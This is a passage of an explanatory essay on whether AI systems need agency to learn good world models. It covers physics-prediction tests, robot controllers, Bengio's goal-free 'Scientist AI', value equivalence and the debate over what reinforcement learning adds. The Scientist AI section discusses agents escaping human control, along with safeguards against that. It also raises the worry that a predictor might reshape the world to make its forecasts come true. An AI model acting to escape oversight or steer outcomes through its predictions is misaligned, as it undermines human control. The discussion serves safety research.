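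The first column supports LeCun. In simple scenes, V-JEPA distinguished possible from impossible events almost perfectly after only watching videos, while Gemini scored close to chance. In realistic scenes, this advantage nearly disappeared. V-JEPA 2 had trained on far more hours of video than any child has seen, so a shortage of video can't fully explain the result. Memory may be the problem, because objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2 than in the older test and the predictive networks process only a short stretch of video at a time. Another possibility is that children learn some of how objects behave by handling them, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

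All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well the leading models of 2026 would do. Scientific American mentions another 2025 test in which models that combine vision and language had "near-random accuracy when distinguishing motion trajectories".

### Robot controllers built on language models

Defenders of language models can reply that these models already control robots. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers take a language model that also accepts images and train it further on recordings of robots. In one common design, they divide each movement into small steps and give every step its own token, so the model moves the arm the same way it writes a sentence, by predicting the next token. The model keeps what it learned from text, which helps it follow instructions about objects that weren't in the recordings.

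Zholus and colleagues tested two controllers of this kind, π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, on the same type of arm as RoboJEPA.

| Success rate on a real arm (%) | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5 | 0 | 53 |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67 | 50 | 27 |

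On pick and place, the hardest task, π₀.₅ succeeded about twice as often as the best RoboJEPA model. This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models are a dead end for physical tasks. The RoboJEPA models did much better on the other two tasks.

Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The systems were trained differently, and a picture shows the controller exactly where the object should end up, while with an instruction it has to work that out. The failures at lifting may also have little to do with physics. The recordings used to fine-tune the language-based controllers seldom contain the word "lift", so π₀.₅ might have lifted the object if the instruction had been worded differently.

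Dreamer 4's experiments offer a fairer comparison. Hafner and colleagues also trained a Minecraft agent from Gemma 3, a language-and-vision model that had already trained on much more data than Dreamer 4. Both agents had access to the same recorded play. The Gemma 3 agent made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games and Dreamer 4 in 29%. Part of that difference came from Dreamer 4's practice, but a version of Dreamer 4 that only imitated the players also beat the Gemma 3 agent. This suggests that learning to predict the game helped more than general knowledge from text and images.

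Even in this comparison, only one side had learned to predict what happens in Minecraft, since Gemma 3 had learned only which actions players took. The Qwen models trained on agents' records show that a language model can also learn to predict the results of actions. A fair test would first train the language model to do so.

The two approaches are also merging. Hou and colleagues report that developers now use world models to train and test controllers built on language models, partly because controllers that only react to what they see struggle with long tasks and accumulating errors. *La-JEPA* (2026) describes a controller that learns at the same time to predict future views and to choose movements. It chooses each movement using only its representation of the present, so the predictions help by shaping that representation during training rather than by letting the robot look ahead.

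Like the Atari scores, these success rates measure a world model only indirectly. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for testing what a model predicts when someone sets the action from outside, as with the visitor sent over the bridge. A tester could put a cup in the same place many times, have a robot arm make a different movement each time, and compare the results with each system's predictions. Yu and colleagues note that such data are much harder to collect than ordinary video, because someone has to reset the scene before each trial.

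## The case that good world models need no agency

V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 learned their world models from recordings of people's actions, and only afterwards used those models to pursue goals. Some researchers go further and argue that prediction alone can produce a good world model. There are also reasons to think that pursuing goals can make a model worse.

### Predicting whatever produced the text

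Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a network trained on human text can learn more than the writers knew, because a text can be harder to predict than to write. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes, and one line reads "8633, 89, 97". The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a network that reads from left to right has to factor 8633 to predict the primes.

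Yudkowsky finds the same asymmetry in ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and a news story may report something nobody could have foreseen. Human mistakes are another example. An actress playing a forgetful man has to work out what he would forget, but doing so doesn't make her forgetful.

Sutskever made a similar claim to Patel in 2023. To predict the next token well, he said, a network has to understand "the underlying reality" that produced it, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote it. Together, the two make roughly this argument:

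1. Pre-training rewards a network for giving a higher probability to the text that actually follows.
2. People, experiments and events produced that text.
3. Beyond some point, a network can predict the text better only by modelling what produced it.
4. Therefore a network that predicts text well enough has a model of those people, experiments and events.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post disputed his further claim that the training task is harder than being a human, arguing that people also face tasks they could always do better. A more defensible claim is that pre-training keeps rewarding improvement after a network reaches human level.

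But a network won't necessarily acquire an ability just because training rewards it. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a list of scrambled codes, each followed by the text it came from. Training would reward a network for breaking the code, however unlikely it is to succeed. The reward can also be tiny. Suppose a paper reports one of two possible results, and a network that understands the physics gives the true one a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5. It gains log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits on that word. If one word in 10,000 is like this, the average gain is less than 0.0001 bits per word, so training will probably improve many other things first.

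### The cheapest rule that works

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a computer scientist at Brown University, rejects the third premise. He argues that next-token training keeps only what helps to predict the next token, so a network will probably learn something easier than a world model if that is enough for prediction. One of his examples is a rule that researchers found in Othello-GPT: if B4 doesn't come before A4 in the list of moves, B4 is empty. The rule fails whenever a player puts a disc on B4 later. The network that fitted ellipses to planetary orbits without learning about gravity is another case of a simple rule that worked.

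Spiegel suspects that language models treat facts about the world as if they were grammar. People know that "the fridge is in the apple" is absurd because they know how big fridges and apples are. A system that had never perceived either could instead learn a grammatical rule that allows "the apple is in the fridge" but not the reverse. It would need a separate rule for every sensible combination, but Spiegel thinks a huge body of text makes this possible.

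However, the special rules do not always take less storage. For 10,000 nouns there are about 100 million ordered pairs, while a list of rough sizes has only 10,000 entries and shows which object is larger in most pairs. A network that had seen only a few hundred pairs might do best to memorise them, but one that had to handle millions would need to store far less if it learned the sizes, which amount to a small model of the world. So premise 3 holds for some subjects and fails for others, depending on how varied the text is and how much a network would have to store to use a shortcut.

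Spiegel's remedy is to base learning on embodiment and interaction with an environment. His argument about simple rules applies there too, because training by reward also doesn't require an agent to learn more than it needs to get the reward. The Breakout player, for example, chose all its own moves but learned only patterns of pixels.

### A scientist without aims

Even an excellent predictor of text may say false things. If most people who mention a town's bridge give the wrong date for it, the most probable continuation of "The bridge opened in" is the wrong date. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would avoid this error. It would treat the fact that someone wrote a date as evidence, and the real date and the writer's motives as hidden causes of what was written. Bengio described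 marking verified facts and people's claims differently in the training data in a later talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025).

Bengio and colleagues accept much of the first part of the agency claim. They say language models learn to model human language more than the world and don't clearly separate causes from effects. But they want to fix this without adding agency, because they fear very capable agents could escape human control.

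Bengio and his colleagues divide agency into affordances (the ways a system can act), goal-directedness and intelligence. A system is goal-directed if it prefers some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning. The Scientist AI they propose would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and would only estimate probabilities. Bengio compares it to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without favouring any outcome.

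The design has two parts. A world model proposes causal theories and weights them by

P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−length) · P(data | theory),

where the length is the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so each extra bit halves a theory's weight before the data count. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) · P(theory | data).

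The averaging matters in the barometer example because the diary fitted both theories equally well. If someone forces the needle down, the chance of a storm is 0.2 on the air-pressure theory and 0.8 on the needle theory. The inference machine gives the theories equal weight and outputs 0.5, which fairly reflects the uncertainty about which is right. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training often makes a network fit only one of several equally good explanations, so it might output 0.8 with high confidence.

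The preference for short theories can mislead, though. If describing the hidden air pressure takes three more bits, the needle theory starts with eight times the weight and the answer rises to about 0.73. Pushing the needle would correct this error, which more diary entries wouldn't do.

### Who chooses the experiments?

The most serious objection to the Scientist AI is that a good scientist looks for evidence that would decide between theories, which means choosing actions for a purpose. If the system has to do this, it seems to be an agent.

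Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can propose experiments without wanting any particular result. They would train a separate generator to suggest experiments, with a probability that increases with how much each is likely to reduce the uncertainty about the theories. People would then carry out the experiments and add the results to the data. For the two barometer theories at equal weight, another day of watching has an expected gain of zero. Forcing the needle down for a day has an expected gain of

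1 − H(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits,

where H(0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits is the uncertainty that would remain about the storm even if one knew which theory was true. The calculation picks out the right experiment, and the system never touches the barometer.

Bengio and colleagues want the system to remember nothing between questions, so that the generator doesn't become an agent. A second copy of the system would screen out dangerous experiments. They also admit that a system rewarded for accurate predictions over the long term might try to make the world more predictable, so they would train it on a fixed dataset that its answers can't change.

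The reply is a better argument against the need for goals than against the need for action. Together, the generator and the people who carry out its suggestions are still learning actively. The design assigns acting and modelling to different parts, but it still relies on interventions to settle what causes what. It may also be slow, because an agent could test a guess about a program thousands of times before a person approved the first run.

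A prediction can also affect whether it comes true. If the system predicts a petrol shortage, drivers may fill their tanks and cause one, but a prediction of ample supply may also come true. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor could in effect choose between such outcomes. They propose asking it what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. That removes the choice, but the forecast then describes a world slightly different from the one in which people will use it.

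Parts of the proposal have worked on a small scale. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, as progress that didn't require an agent. AlphaFold learned from structures already determined in laboratories. The paper also cites the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although playing it well takes a large network. A complete model of how a game works can therefore be much simpler than the skill of winning it.

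But nobody can write down the rules of the world the way programmers can write down the rules of Go. Bengio and colleagues concede that systems which must learn their world model have generally been less successful, and that their own preferred methods have been tried only on short theories in particular fields. Bengio was still arguing for the proposal in 2026, in an invited talk entitled *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*. The proposal is a reason to think that understanding and goals can be separated, but it doesn't yet demonstrate this at the scale of today's language models.

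### What a goal lets an agent ignore

An agent can be perfect at its task and still have a poor model of its surroundings. Christopher Grimm, André Barreto and colleagues, including David Silver, made this precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They call two models value equivalent if they give the same results in the calculations an agent uses to evaluate its choices. For every state, every policy in some set and every value function v in another set, the models must agree on

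E[r + γ · v(s′)].

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, v(s′) is the value of that state, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The models needn't predict the same next state.

Imagine two versions of the town in which an agent drives from Station Square to the hospital and loses a point for every minute on the road. Crossing the bridge takes five minutes. A traffic officer on the far side then sends each car down either Quay Street or Market Street, and both take another ten minutes. In the first town the officer sends 90% of cars down Quay Street, and in the second only 10%. The expected time is

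- 5 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 15 minutes in the first town, and
- 5 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 15 minutes in the second.

The ring road takes 25 minutes, so the best policy is the same in both towns. The agent's reward will never lead it to tell the towns apart, and a model that gives the two streets equal chances is just as good for planning. A system trained to predict which street comes next would learn the difference.

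The agent's ignorance becomes a problem when something changes. Suppose roadworks make the trip down Market Street take 30 minutes. The route over the bridge now takes 17 minutes on average in the first town and 33 in the second, where the agent should switch to the ring road. An agent that never learned how often the officer uses each street can't tell which town it is in without more trips.

Grimm and colleagues consider this kind of ignorance useful because a network with limited capacity shouldn't use it on details that don't affect its decisions. DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman strength at Go and chess with an internal model trained to predict only rewards, values and good moves. Grimm and colleagues also show that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the agent has to evaluate more policies with more value functions, until only a perfect model is left. An agent can therefore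 manage with a poor model if its goal is narrow, but not if its range of goals is wide enough, much as in the theorems about capable agents.

Text predictors have a similar blind spot, because they can ignore anything that never affects what people write. But people write for millions of different purposes, so somebody writing about Market Street probably mentioned the officer.

### The road not taken

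Goals also affect which data an agent collects. Suppose the agent's first trip on the ring road takes 45 minutes because of an accident. It goes back to the bridge, which takes about 15, and never has a reason to try the ring road again. After 1,000 trips, it has 999 records of the bridge and one of the ring road. It still overestimates the ring road's usual travel time by 20 minutes, which matters only if the bridge closes.

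The usual remedy is to explore, for instance by taking the ring road on a random 5% of trips. That would give the agent about 50 records and a much better estimate. But each of those trips takes ten minutes longer, which adds about 500 minutes in total, so an agent that cares only about arriving quickly has a reason to explore as little as possible. The agent's data narrows because of the goal it pursues, and a well-chosen goal, such as seeking out surprises, could widen the data instead.

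Something like this may already happen in language models. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Sutskever wondered why models that do well on hard tests can fix one bug but introduce another, then bring the first one back. One explanation, which he called whimsical, is that reinforcement learning makes them "a little too single-minded". The other is that companies have to choose the tasks for this training and tend to pick ones that resemble the public tests. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but has a less successful career than a student who practised for 100. Developers don't face this choice in pre-training because they use all the text they can get.

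Sutskever doesn't think pre-training is enough either. He told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that a 15-year-old knows far less than a model, but more deeply.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

If a language model gains new abilities when it learns from the results of its own outputs, that is some support for the agency claim. If this training only makes the model use what it learned from text more reliably, the support is weaker. Researchers have argued over this since 2025, mostly by means of a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then for one problem

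pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model has a 0.3 chance per try of solving each of 60 problems, and a 0.02 chance of solving each of 40 harder ones. Reinforcement learning raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to zero. With one try per problem, the trained model solves 54% of the problems on average and the base model 19%. With 256 tries per problem, the base model solves nearly all 100, while the trained model solves only 60.

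Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one try, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had many tries. The base models also already assigned fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained versions wrote. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did extend what it could solve, so in these experiments passive learning from a better source added more than practice did.

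One difficulty is that a model can reach a correct answer by luck. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition often used in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions, and guessing can't explain their results in programming. But when Wen, Liu and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025) counted only answers with correct reasoning, as judged by another language model, the trained model kept its lead on AIME problems even with many tries.

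The training may also have been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed however many tries it had. The gains were smallest where the original was already good. But the original had also learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model, so its abilities did not come from pre-training alone.

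Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply one operation to the result of another. It learned to combine operations in ways it hadn't practised, including in longer chains than it had trained on. Ordinary next-token training on the same data didn't produce this ability. The result is evidence that practice helps, although the model already knew each operation.

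Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer a way to reconcile these findings in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Using artificial problems and models whose training history they controlled, they found that reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities when pre-training had left room for improvement and the tasks were just beyond what the model could already do. The 2026 EnvACE results, in which a model improved by practising on tool replies it had made up, give the other side some support.

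Most of this evidence concerns problems that a model can solve by reasoning from what it is given. Pass@k is a poor guide to what a model knows about an unfamiliar environment, where such reasoning may not be enough. Suppose that one of 16 coloured blocks opens a gate in a new game. A model that guesses at random has a 96% chance of naming the right block at least once in 50 tries. An agent that has tried the blocks can name the right one on its first try. Their pass@50 scores are almost the same, although only the agent knows which block opens the gate.
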